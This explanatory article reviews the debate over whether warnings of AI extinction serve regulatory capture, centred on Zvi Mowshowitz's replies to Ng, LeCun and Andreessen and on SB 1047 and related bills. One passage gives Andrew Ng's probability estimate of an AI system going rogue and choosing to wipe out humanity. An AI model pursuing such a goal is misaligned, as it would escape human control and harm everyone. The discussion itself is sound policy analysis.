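# Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to the claim that warnings of AI extinction serve regulatory capture

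## What is the claim that AI extinction warnings serve regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes rules or regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. Since 2023, several prominent people in AI have argued that talk of human extinction helps bring this about, because large AI companies use it to frighten governments into passing rules that only large AI companies can afford to follow. These critics include Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain; Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. They are criticizing the idea of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and thinks the risk is real, has answered them many times.

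### How a rule can protect the companies it binds

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as industry influence that leads to policy outcomes detrimental to the public interest. This includes weak rules, as when an industry persuades its regulator to leave it alone. But the charge against the extinction warnings concerns strict rules, which an established company may welcome because they keep competitors out.

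Many US states, for example, require professional hair braiders to complete hundreds of hours of training for a licence. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (2026), Ng grants that braiding carries a slight risk of lice or infection but thinks the requirement stifles small businesses for very little gain in safety. Salons that already hold licences face less competition because of the requirement, so they have a reason to defend it whether or not it protects customers.

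In AI the usual mechanism is the fixed cost of compliance, which stays about the same however large the company is. A writer at From the New World, a newsletter hostile to AI regulation, cites an estimate by the policy analyst Will Rinehart that one federal reporting rule could take a business up to 1,140 hours of work. If each hour costs $150, the bill is $171,000. That is 17 percent of the revenue of a startup with $1 million, but a company with $10 billion in revenue would hardly notice it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also already employ the lawyers and security teams that a complex certification process requires, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out, while startups and open-source developers would have to find them.

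Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot control what they do with the copies. A law that made developers answer for later misuse would therefore burden open-weight developers more than a company that keeps its model on its own servers. This all assumes that the rule applies to small developers. If a law exempts companies below a certain size, they do not pay the fixed cost.

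### How the charge arose in 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. He proposed that Congress create an agency to license AI models above some level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. Altman also said that regulation should not slow down small startups or open-source projects, but critics remembered the licensing proposal, in which the company with the best-known product in the market asked the government to decide who else could build one.

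Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Business Insider reported that Altman signed it, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. All three run frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Hundreds of others signed, including the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's Turing Award with LeCun. The statement contained no proposal for licensing or any other law.

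The accusation of capture became prominent in late October, around the time President Biden signed an executive order on AI. In a post on X dated 29 October, which DailyAI reproduced, LeCun wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He complained to the physicist Max Tegmark that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research. He warned that if they succeeded, a handful of companies would control AI. LeCun called the academics fear-mongers and said that few of their colleagues agreed with them, but he accused only the three executives of lobbying.

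LeCun's employer, Meta, also had a stake. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* noted that the company relied on open models such as its own LLaMA, and The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023) described technology companies on both sides of the open-source question lobbying for rules that suited them. Anyone who dismisses Altman's testimony because of his interests should discount LeCun's for the same reason.

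Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* in the same week that some large technology companies would prefer not to compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human ...", and that lobbyists had used that fear as a weapon. He described two bad ideas, that AI could make humanity extinct and that governments should therefore license it, and called their combination "massively, colossally dumb". He thought licensing would crush innovation. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) also quotes him in favour of "thoughtful regulation".

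Ben Thompson, who writes a newsletter on the technology business, saw "some of the most cynical attempts at regulatory capture" in the industry's history behind the executive order. In Stratechery's *Attenuating Innovation (AI)*, he wrote that the policy analyst Gregory Allen had told him the extinction statement did much to alarm Washington, so he counted its signatures by company. He found 81 from Google, 30 from OpenAI, 15 from Anthropic, seven from Microsoft, two from junior employees of Meta, and none from Apple or Amazon. He concluded that the early winners in AI seemed the most eager to raise the alarm, but had not stopped their own work. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive whom Thompson quotes with approval, called the order "a clear case of regulatory capture" in Hardcore Software's *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*.

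Thompson admitted that his reading of the signatures was "ultra-cynical". In his account, Google signed because caution suited a company that was slow to release products, Apple and Amazon did not sign because they were waiting for the market to come to them, and Meta did not sign because it released its models freely. Because this account gives a separate reason for each company, it could have explained many other combinations of signatures. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly out of concern about safety, so their staff would probably have signed even if no law were expected.

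### What Ng wanted instead

Ng gave his fullest account in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (December 2023). He wrote that large companies hype fear to obtain licensing or reporting requirements that would "pull up the ladder" behind them, that nonprofits raise money to fight "the phantoms they conjured", and that individuals earn attention and speaking fees. But he also wrote that some people who spread these fears are sincere.

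His own proposal was to regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. He compared AI models to electric motors. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a two-horsepower one, but either could run machinery in a laboratory that makes bioweapons, so he thought it made sense to regulate weapons and medical devices rather than motors. For that reason he rejected the compute threshold in Biden's order, which applies a rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

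Ng did want heavier duties for some companies. He argued that requirements should grow with an application's reach, because a chatbot with 100 million users can do more harm than a research project with 100, and its owner can better afford to comply. He also asked for more transparency from the largest platforms and for money so that government agencies could estimate the risks properly. Ng therefore agrees with supporters of compute thresholds that a law can be designed to spare small companies. They disagree about what the law should measure and whether it should regulate the models at all.

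### The argument in steps

Together these statements amount to an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. The people who warn of extinction are insincere.
2. The frontier labs want regulation.
3. That regulation would burden smaller rivals and the developers of open-weight models.
4. Governments should therefore discount the warnings and reject the rules.

Few critics apply the first step to everyone who gives the warnings. Ng allows that some are sincere, and Andreessen, in a June 2023 essay, divided advocates of AI rules into earnest "Baptists" and "bootleggers" out for profit.

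The fourth step contains two conclusions: that the warnings should be discounted and that the rules should be rejected. The first depends on the motive version of the charge, which is that people warn of extinction because they or their backers profit from the regulation that follows. One can test this by looking at who gives the warnings, what they stand to gain and how they behave when a bill is being considered. The second depends on the effect version, which is that the rules would favour large companies, whatever the motives of those who ask for them, and one can test this by reading the bill. Either version could be true without the other, since an honest campaigner may win a law that entrenches Google, and a cynical executive may ask for one that binds only the executive's own company.

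Neither version by itself bears on whether the risk is real. If an executive would warn of extinction whether or not the danger existed, listeners should ignore the warning and judge the risk by other evidence, but they shouldn't treat the warning as evidence of safety. Ng has since drawn a comparison with oil companies, which he writes spent years stirring up fear of nuclear power. Even if this is true, one would still have to look at the safety record of nuclear plants to learn whether the fear was excessive, because the oil companies had the same motive either way.

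The effect version of the claim also leaves open how serious the danger is. A rule that favours large companies weakens competition, and a legislator has to weigh that harm against whatever danger the rule averts. If the danger is serious, the harm to competition may be a reason to redraft the rule instead of dropping it.

Ng also has an argument about the risk itself that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. In his Senate statement he multiplied three guesses about the next 100 years: a chance below 0.1 percent that a leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity, below 1 percent that other AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it, and below 1 percent that it gains the means to kill everyone. These upper limits multiply to one in 10 million. He presented the calculation as an illustration with debatable assumptions, and the result is very sensitive to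 them. Someone who put each step at 10 percent would get one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times higher.

### Where Ng stands in 2026

Ng still makes this charge but has softened some of the remarks around it. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), a letter in his newsletter The Batch, he writes that he respects the intellectual honesty of anyone sincerely concerned about extinction, though he deeply disagrees. He reserves his anger for lobbyists and politicians who spread whatever message tests well, and for companies "pursuing regulatory capture or seeking to promote the power of their technology". In the same letter he backs a White House proposal for preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws.

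Wanting to promote a technology is a different motive from wanting to regulate it. Ng wrote in an earlier letter, *The Psychology of AI Doom* (The Batch, 2025), that a few entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers of their products to interest investors. A company with that aim could profit from the warnings while fighting every regulatory bill, so proof that the labs opposed regulation would not rule out hype.

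By June 2026 Ng was willing to accept some government involvement with the models themselves. He called a new executive order "a reasonable compromise", though "a close call". Anthropic's Mythos model had become much better at finding software vulnerabilities, which Ng considered a legitimate risk, unlike extinction. The order set up a voluntary framework for frontier labs to share models with the government, so he was not endorsing binding duties. He still thought that no regulation is often better than too much.

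In September, Andrew Ng told Bloomberg TV that extinction warnings were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was again stoking fear for publicity and to shape regulation. According to Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, Ng was responding to a wave of posts that began when an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Ng saw the posts as a campaign, but The Next Web, Constantin's outlet, found that people were imitating one another without coordination.

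### Who Mowshowitz is

Mowshowitz, a former trader and professional Magic: The Gathering player, writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, which includes a long weekly survey of AI news. Outside AI, he usually favours deregulation. He founded Balsa Research, a nonprofit that seeks to repeal the Jones Act, a 1920 law that reserves shipping between American ports for American-built ships. When the head of the libertarian Cato Institute wrote against AI regulation, Mowshowitz conceded in *AI #132 Part 2* that the institute's standard arguments are mostly correct in most contexts. He called the claim that regulations favour the big players "typically very true, but bizarrely applied especially in AI".

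He makes an exception for AI because he believes that sufficiently advanced systems could kill everyone, a risk his weekly survey covers in a regular section. He has grown weary of the dispute, writing in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) that "We are doomed to the same discussions eternally". He was describing an early analysis of a new bill, which found that the bill would not kill open source but condemned it anyway because a regulator could later move the thresholds.

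Mowshowitz's first main reply to the charge of capture is that most people who warn of extinction do not work for the AI companies and have nothing to gain from rules that favour those companies. His second is that the big companies mostly fought binding rules for the largest developers when legislators drafted them, as in California's SB 1047 of 2024.

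## Do the people who warn of extinction work for the AI companies?

Most of them do not, although several of the best known do. Ng accused large technology companies of creating the fear but named nobody, so Business Insider listed some prominent people who had voiced it: Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis, who each ran an AI company; Hinton, who had left Google that spring; and Bengio, a professor in Montreal. Company staff made up a smaller share of the people who signed the extinction statement. By Thompson's count, 135 of the several hundred signatories worked for Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Meta.

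### What Mowshowitz wrote in late 2023

In a weekly post in November 2023, Mowshowitz sorted the objections to Biden's executive order into three groups. The first was that regulation would strangle AI as it had strangled other industries. The second was that regulators would act too early, lock in their mistakes and end up helping the incumbents. He thought both worries were reasonable. The third was that any warning of more than ordinary harm was a ploy by OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and perhaps Anthropic. He wrote that this story "has never made much sense" and added, "My direct experience strongly contradicts it."

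For readers without that experience, Mowshowitz offered one public fact, which was that Bruce Reed, the White House official in charge of Biden's AI policy, had long been hostile to large technology companies. Mowshowitz found it hard to believe that people who saw the order as a way to rein in these companies were really working for them. He took for granted that Google and Microsoft were trying to tilt the rules in their favour. He was also "rather confident" that Altman had not arranged the order's compute threshold, but he gave no evidence for this.

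Mowshowitz hardly mentioned motives when he answered Ng directly in *Reactions to the Executive Order* (November 2023). Ng had objected that small companies would eventually cross the threshold and that reporting duties tend to grow. Mowshowitz agreed that the danger lay in the later stages, but argued that a rule about applications would need far more intrusive monitoring than a rule about large training runs. He discussed regulatory capture only in response to Bindu Reddy, the chief executive of Abacus.AI and an opponent of the order, who had concluded that "If anything, this isn't good for OpenAI". He predicted that there would still be "endless complaints" of capture by OpenAI.

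He wrote only briefly about Thompson and LeCun in his other posts that month. In *AI #36* he described Thompson's essay as one of those that attributed all safety concerns to regulatory capture, and referred readers to *Reactions to the Executive Order*. In *On the UK Summit* he remarked that LeCun "can never resist taking shots". In these posts he mostly asserts that the people who warn of extinction are independent and offers little evidence, so the claim needs support from elsewhere.

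### Evidence that the warnings are independent

The fear is older than the AI companies, so they did not invent it to protect their market. Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, grants that the present panic about AI is not the first, and links to an article on Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who died in 1964. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Some of the labs' founders started companies because they shared the fear, which is why the labs and many of their critics come from the same small circle.

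Some of the people who warn of extinction have no visible stake in the labs. Before the British government's AI summit in November 2023, a group of Chinese and Western scientists declared that AI may pose an existential risk "in the coming decades". The signatories included Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao, a leading computer scientist in Beijing. They called for independent audits and for leading developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, which would cost the labs more than anyone else. It is hard to see what Yao would gain from OpenAI's market share. But the scientists also wanted governments to register powerful open-source models and their copies, which is the kind of rule LeCun feared.

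Many of the people most alarmed about extinction also criticize the labs. *AI #36* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the danger since around 2000, commenting on an interview with Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Yudkowsky concluded that Legg either had no plan for making an AI's inner motives safe or had none he would defend in public. Mowshowitz thought Legg's proposals "even more doomed than usual". The same month, people protested against OpenAI at Altman's talk in Cambridge.

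In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, among them Encode, a small advocacy group that co-sponsored California's SB 53, a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI, which Musk was suing, said it wanted to know whether he was behind the groups. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, replied that Musk did not fund Encode and that OpenAI had also demanded the group's private messages about SB 53. Mowshowitz called the subpoenas "paranoid lawfare" and considered the Musk case a pretext for attacking people who had backed the bill. A company would have little reason to do this to its own front group, so the episode is strong evidence that Encode was not working for OpenAI. It is weaker evidence against ties to OpenAI's competitors, which OpenAI said it suspected.

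### What technology executives say about extinction

If fear of extinction serves large technology companies, one would expect their chief executives to spread it. In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely checked this by collecting what the heads of the most valuable technology companies had said about the risk. Of the eight executives whose record Lovely discusses, only Elon Musk had stated outright that AI poses an existential risk.

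Three of the chief executives dismissed the idea. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Three more avoided it. Tim Cook of Apple answered a question about extinction by calling for regulation, Andy Jassy of Amazon wrote to shareholders only about benefits, and Lovely could find no statement by C. C. Wei of the chipmaker TSMC. Sundar Pichai of Google is harder to place. He told CBS that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology, but the CBS narrator took him to mean disinformation and fake images.

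Lovely also retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. In 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting to get him to tone down his warnings, and brought several Facebook researchers, including LeCun, for support. Zuckerberg feared that lawmakers would come to see companies like Facebook as dangerous. At that time, at least, he expected the warnings to bring regulation that would hurt his company.

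This is good evidence against the idea that Big Tech as a whole is behind the warnings. But LeCun had accused the labs, whose heads had all signed the extinction statement. Microsoft, Google and Amazon had also invested heavily in OpenAI or Anthropic, so they could profit from rules that protected those labs even if their own chief executives said nothing.

Even the heads of the labs became more optimistic as their companies grew. By late 2023 Altman expected "the best world ever", and in October 2024 Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on the good that AI could do. Lovely attributed the change mostly to investor pressure and fear of regulation. One reader objected that Altman's record also fits someone who used the warnings to raise money and dropped them when they became inconvenient. Lovely largely agreed that this was possible, and thought OpenAI had gained more than anyone from the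 hype, but guessed that Altman had believed the warnings in 2015. A lab employee who had discussed the matter privately with the people concerned told Lovely that the worry was usually genuine.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The critics' best answer is that the warnings can help AI companies no matter who the people giving them work for. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how two groups with nothing in common could support the same law. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban the sale of alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers wanted the same ban because it shut their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a moral reason for the ban that they could repeat in public, and the bootleggers profited. The two groups never had to meet, and sincere Baptists helped the bootleggers more than hired ones would have.

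The model is most useful where a law could take several forms, because the Baptists mainly want a law and the bootleggers care about the details. In 1977 the US Congress in effect required new coal power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned clean coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air. Eastern producers of high-sulphur coal wanted to keep customers who might otherwise have switched to cleaner Western coal, and this version of the law helped them keep those customers.

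Andreessen applied the Baptists and bootleggers model to AI in June 2023. His Baptists are people who believe in the danger ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from startups and open source. He argues that the bootleggers usually win, and that the Baptists give them cover even when the Baptists are right. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress passed it to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and the same banks then grew much larger. Their growth alone does not show that they shaped the law or that the law made them grow. LeCun's complaint about academics "giving ammunition" was a shorter version of the same argument.

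Andreessen then stretches the model by suggesting that anyone paid a salary or grant to spread alarm about AI is "probably a Bootlegger". Yandle's bootleggers profit because the law removes their competitors. A university researcher who studies AI risk may have a financial reason to keep people worried, but would earn nothing from a cartel of AI companies. Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, followed one of Andreessen's links about people "paid to attack AI" and found Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits and some causes for concern.

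Mowshowitz's first response, an essay of June 2023, proposed that Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen treat attitudes to progress as a single dial, so that any concession about AI would turn it down for every other technology too. The essay did not address the model. One reader thought it more likely that both men had chosen their conclusion before looking at the arguments. Both explanations concern why Andreessen might say what he says, and Mowshowitz rejects that kind of reasoning when critics apply it to safety advocates.

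By November Mowshowitz had a better answer. He conceded that if rules meant to crack down on big corporations ended up helping them, "that would not be a shock. It happens a lot." But he also replied to an open letter in which Andreessen, LeCun and Cowen warned that requiring developers to prove models safe would leave the field to a few big companies. If only those companies can show that a dangerous model is safe, he argued, the government can let only them build it, let anyone build it without proof, or let nobody build it. He rejected letting anyone build it without proof, and wrote that the option of letting nobody build it "makes some very excellent points".

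Someone who would accept a ban on everyone is hardly trying to protect the labs. Bootleggers profit from a ban only while they can keep selling, and the largest labs could not profit from a rule that stopped them. But legislators were considering reports, audits and liability rather than such a rule, and a company could still gain from well-meant support for those measures.

### Money and careers

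The advocates have several documented ties to the labs. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, took part. Both are among the largest donors to AI safety groups, Moskovitz mainly through the foundation Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving. In 2017 the foundation also granted OpenAI $30 million and took a seat on its board, with the stated aim of influencing its approach to safety. Mowshowitz himself has helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances.

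Tallinn and Moskovitz therefore had a financial interest in Anthropic's success. This is weak evidence of their motive, because both were funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The pause would have applied to Anthropic too, but it would also have helped OpenAI's competitors catch up. Musk, who signed the call, announced a competitor four months later. A more plausible concern is that groups funded by these investors may hesitate to criticize a company in which their donor owns shares.

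Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was also paying, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for fellows to work on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. A foundation worried about extinction had therefore bought unusual access to lawmakers, but this doesn't show that the fellows were serving the labs, since the only financial link to a lab was through the donor's investments.

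People also move between the two sides. Jade Leung led OpenAI's work on the governance of advanced AI, including regulation, before joining the British government's AI taskforce in 2023. The taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *On the UK Summit*, said the hardest part of the job was persuading leading researchers to join, because the government could not match the labs' pay. Greed is a poor explanation for leaving a lab for the government, though an official may still sympathize with former colleagues. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and held its seat on OpenAI's board, went to work for Anthropic in 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

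Mowshowitz disapproves of some safety jobs at AI labs. In the podcast *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, he told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that its guidelines on working at AI labs were "very wrong". He would accept a safety job only at a lab whose safety work was genuine and would not make its models more capable. Anyone who hopes for a job at a lab has a reason to stay on good terms with it, but that would tend to soften their demands for regulation.

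The case that best fits the motive version of the charge involved a startup rather than a frontier lab. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, and he had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests and secures AI systems. Opponents of the bill pointed out that Gray Swan could sell its services to developers who had to comply. Hendrycks gave up his stake in July 2024, while the bill was still being debated, and continued to support it, which suggests that money was not his main reason.

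### Had the advocates thought about capture?

Andreessen calls the Baptists naive. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI who takes the risk of extinction seriously, made a milder complaint in 2024 in the comments on Maxwell Tabarrok's post *AI Regulation is Unsafe*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had just left OpenAI, had commented that supporters of regulation knew very well how often it stifles progress or ends in capture. Ngo replied that he did not think they had "thought very much" about how capture might make an AI catastrophe more likely.

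Ngo's worry depended on how likely one thinks catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance at 80 percent will accept drastic rules to prevent it, while someone who puts it at 10 percent may think those rules risk creating a totalitarian government or a state that is worse than the companies at making AI safe. Ngo thought the two groups might no longer be natural allies.

Kokotajlo was surprised, and recalled raising capture with Ngo many times over two years. He thought he had even called it the most likely outcome. He compared regulation to surgery, which often goes badly but may still be worth trying on a patient who will otherwise die, and said he wanted a few targeted rules instead of more regulation in general. Another commenter said that nearly everyone they knew in serious AI policy work could at least name the obvious ways regulation might backfire. Ngo did not dispute this, but explained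 that he had meant papers, blog posts or talks, "basically anything more than cursory brainstorming", and acknowledged that he might have missed them. Neither reply had cited any such work, and the conversations Kokotajlo remembered were private, so they could not help a legislator draft a rule that would resist capture.

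## Would the proposed rules have protected the large AI companies, and did the companies want them?

Critics directed the claim that regulation would protect the large AI companies mainly at two American measures, Biden's 2023 executive order and California's SB 1047 of 2024. Both spared nearly every small company, and most of the large companies fought SB 1047, so neither measure seems to favor the industry's leaders. The critics have a better case on open-weight models, and the companies that fought SB 1047 might still have welcomed a different kind of law.

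### The executive order and open-weight models

Biden's order required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including their safety precautions. In *On the Executive Order*, Mowshowitz thought that probably no existing model had passed that threshold, though GPT-4 might have. Only a few giant companies could afford to pass it soon, and they only had to file reports, which he thought would cost little compared with the computation. A startup had nothing to file, so it is hard to see how the rule could have kept one out of the market.

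The government could change the threshold at any time. Mowshowitz thought it might eventually have to lower the figure, because better algorithms would make the same amount of computation more dangerous. A lower threshold would have reached smaller companies, as Ng had warned. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, so it is unknown whether the government would have lowered the threshold.

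Mowshowitz accepted that stricter rules could restrict open-weight models more than closed ones. In November 2023 he considered what would happen if the government required safety tests that no open-weight model above some level could pass. "Then you can't have open source models above that level," he wrote. "That's the whole point." Anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it cheaply, so he thought a test had to cover the versions that other people could easily make from it.

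Mowshowitz thereby concedes part of the effect version. Such a rule would leave the market for the most capable models to companies that keep their weights private, which at the time meant mainly OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. He accepts that result because he thinks the alternative could kill everyone. Someone who thinks the danger is as low as Ng does would see the rule as a large favour to three companies with almost no benefit in return.

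### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and three advocacy groups sponsored it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that both houses passed at the end of August, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut down every copy under its own control, and write and publish a safety plan. From 2026, the developer also had to hire an independent auditor every year. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Carnegie Endowment (2024) also lists protections for whistleblowers and a requirement that operators of large computing clusters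 check their customers' identities.

If a developer failed to take reasonable care and its model caused or materially enabled such a harm, the state's attorney general could sue for damages and a fine. The fine was 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Without actual harm or an imminent risk of it, the attorney general could only ask a court to order the developer to change its conduct.

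The bill changed so much on the way that opponents often attacked provisions that legislators had already removed.

| | Spring 2024 | June 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Same as June |
| Who answers for a retrained model | The original developer, however extensive the retraining | The new developer, from 3 × 10^25 operations | The new developer, from 3 × 10^25 operations and above $10 million |
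| Regulator | Frontier Model Division, funded by developers' fees | The same division, under a five-member board | A nine-member board and no division |
| Standard for developers | Reasonable assurance of safety | Reasonable assurance of safety | Reasonable care |

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an official analysis of the June version, the division would have charged developers enough to cover its costs, accredited their auditors and, from 2027, updated the number of operations that brought a model under the law. The board that survived could issue audit rules and nonbinding guidance. It could also change the number of operations, but not the $100 million cost threshold. Mowshowitz expected computing to become so cheap that any run costing $100 million would exceed 10^26 operations anyway. If so, the board could exempt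 more models by raising the number of operations, but lowering it would not bring any more under the law.

### Who would have paid

In *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in May 2024, Mowshowitz argued that SB 1047 would barely affect most of California's AI industry. Developers of smaller models would not even have to fill in a form, and people who built on another company's model would have no duties under the bill. He was blunter in his *Guide to SB 1047*, a post on the August text that answers objections one by one, where he wrote that the bill "literally applies to Big Tech and not to Little Tech".

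That was less true in May. The spring version also covered any model that performed as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so a startup that matched Google's models cheaply would have taken on the same duties as Google. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute called this clause anti-competitive. Mowshowitz replied that its purpose was to catch dangerous models. That may be so, but the startup would have faced the same costs regardless. Legislators dropped the clause by the summer under political pressure, according to the law review article *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026).

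Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs every developer above the final threshold a fixed $2 million. That is 2 percent of a $100 million training run and 0.2 percent of a $1 billion run. A developer that spends $50 million falls below the threshold and pays nothing. Mowshowitz is therefore right that the law would have spared small companies, and it would even have given them a slight advantage over Google. But the critics are right that a fixed cost favours the larger companies among those that have to pay, and a growing company takes on the whole cost at once when it crosses the threshold.

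Mowshowitz conceded in *Asterisk* that the bill might contribute to a moat "to a non-trivial degree" among developers of frontier models, but he expected the moat to be shallow. In the guide, he thought an audit was unlikely to cost more than 1 percent of the training compute, and he cited a thinly traded prediction market that gave an 81 percent chance of audits for under $500,000. *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, likewise guessed that safety testing would add less than 1 percent to the cost of training a model. A company that can spend $100 million on a training run would be unlikely to give up because of that added cost.

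It is harder to judge whether liability would have favoured large companies. The fines rose with the cost of training, so they did not favour them. But damages depended on the harm, and a $500 million judgment that Google could easily pay might bankrupt a smaller competitor.

### What the companies said

OpenAI opposed the bill in a four-page letter in August 2024. The company warned about competitiveness and innovation, but its only specific objection was that the federal government should regulate frontier models instead of a state. Google, Meta and Amazon also opposed the bill, as did trade associations such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce.

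Earlier in the summer, Anthropic had offered to support the bill if legislators abolished the Frontier Model Division and limited enforcement before any harm occurred, among other changes. After a committee adopted many of Anthropic's suggestions, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain and did not formally endorse it. Amodei thought the committee had gone about halfway towards what Anthropic wanted, while Mowshowitz thought it had gone at least 75 percent of the way.

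Elon Musk, whose company xAI was training large models, wrote on 26 August that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. Bindu Reddy thought the bill would hurt xAI and asked why Musk would support it. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's venture capital firm a16z, suggested that Musk had left California and now wanted to damage it, although xAI was still there.

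Mowshowitz inferred from the big companies' opposition that the bill didn't favor them, since a company doesn't usually fight a law that would give it control of the market. When OpenAI's letter appeared, he invited critics to take back their claim that the bill would give OpenAI a permanent monopoly. OpenAI, Google and Meta evidently expected to do better without the bill, which is strong evidence against LeCun's claim that Altman and Hassabis were scaring governments into regulation, at least for this bill.

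Anthropic's case supports the inference less clearly, because the company came to favour the bill after winning changes to it. But the main changes it requested weakened the bill for every covered developer and did nothing to keep competitors out. Mowshowitz was baffled that a company expecting dangerous AI soon would be "terrified of absolutely any form of pre-harm enforcement".

A company may also oppose one law while hoping for another. The licences that Altman proposed in 2023 would keep out competitors who could not get one. SB 1047 kept nobody out and exposed the largest developers to lawsuits, so a company seeking protection could consistently support licences and oppose the bill. It could also prefer a weak federal law to a strong state one. Mowshowitz asked whether OpenAI would support an identical bill in Congress, and suspected that its stated objection was not the real one. If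 he was right, OpenAI was trying to avoid strict rules altogether, which Wei and colleagues would also count as capture if it harmed the public.

### OpenAI and AB 3211

That August OpenAI supported another California bill, AB 3211, which would have required companies to label AI-generated content. Mowshowitz suggested that OpenAI might have hoped AB 3211 would pass in place of SB 1047, or expected to comply with it more easily than its competitors. He thought OpenAI might also have considered the bill good policy, but doubted that this was the main reason.

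He had some evidence for the last of these. OpenAI had withheld for a year a text watermarking method that it considered 99.9 percent effective, and he knew of no other company with anything similar. The original AB 3211 required AI providers of every size to use durable watermarks, and it required a detector with 99 percent accuracy for systems already in use. Mowshowitz thought this version would certainly have helped OpenAI capture the market. But legislators had since cut text from the bill, which removed most of the advantage, and one reader doubted that the advantage had ever been large, because academics could probably build an open-source watermark quickly. Mowshowitz could not obtain OpenAI's letter of support, so he did not know whether the company wrote it before or after the change.

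Here Mowshowitz made the charge of regulatory capture himself, naming a provision and a company that stood to gain from it. OpenAI's support for AB 3211 also weakens its objection to SB 1047, because a company that opposed state regulation on principle would have opposed both bills.

### The critics' answers

a16z's *SB 1047*, an explainer from before the August amendments, objected that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models, and that their fees and fines would fund the regulator. The second objection lapsed when legislators abolished the division. They softened the liability too, but as Mowshowitz read the final text, the original developer still had to take reasonable care over cheap modifications that other people made. That duty would have weighed most on developers of open-weight models such as Meta.

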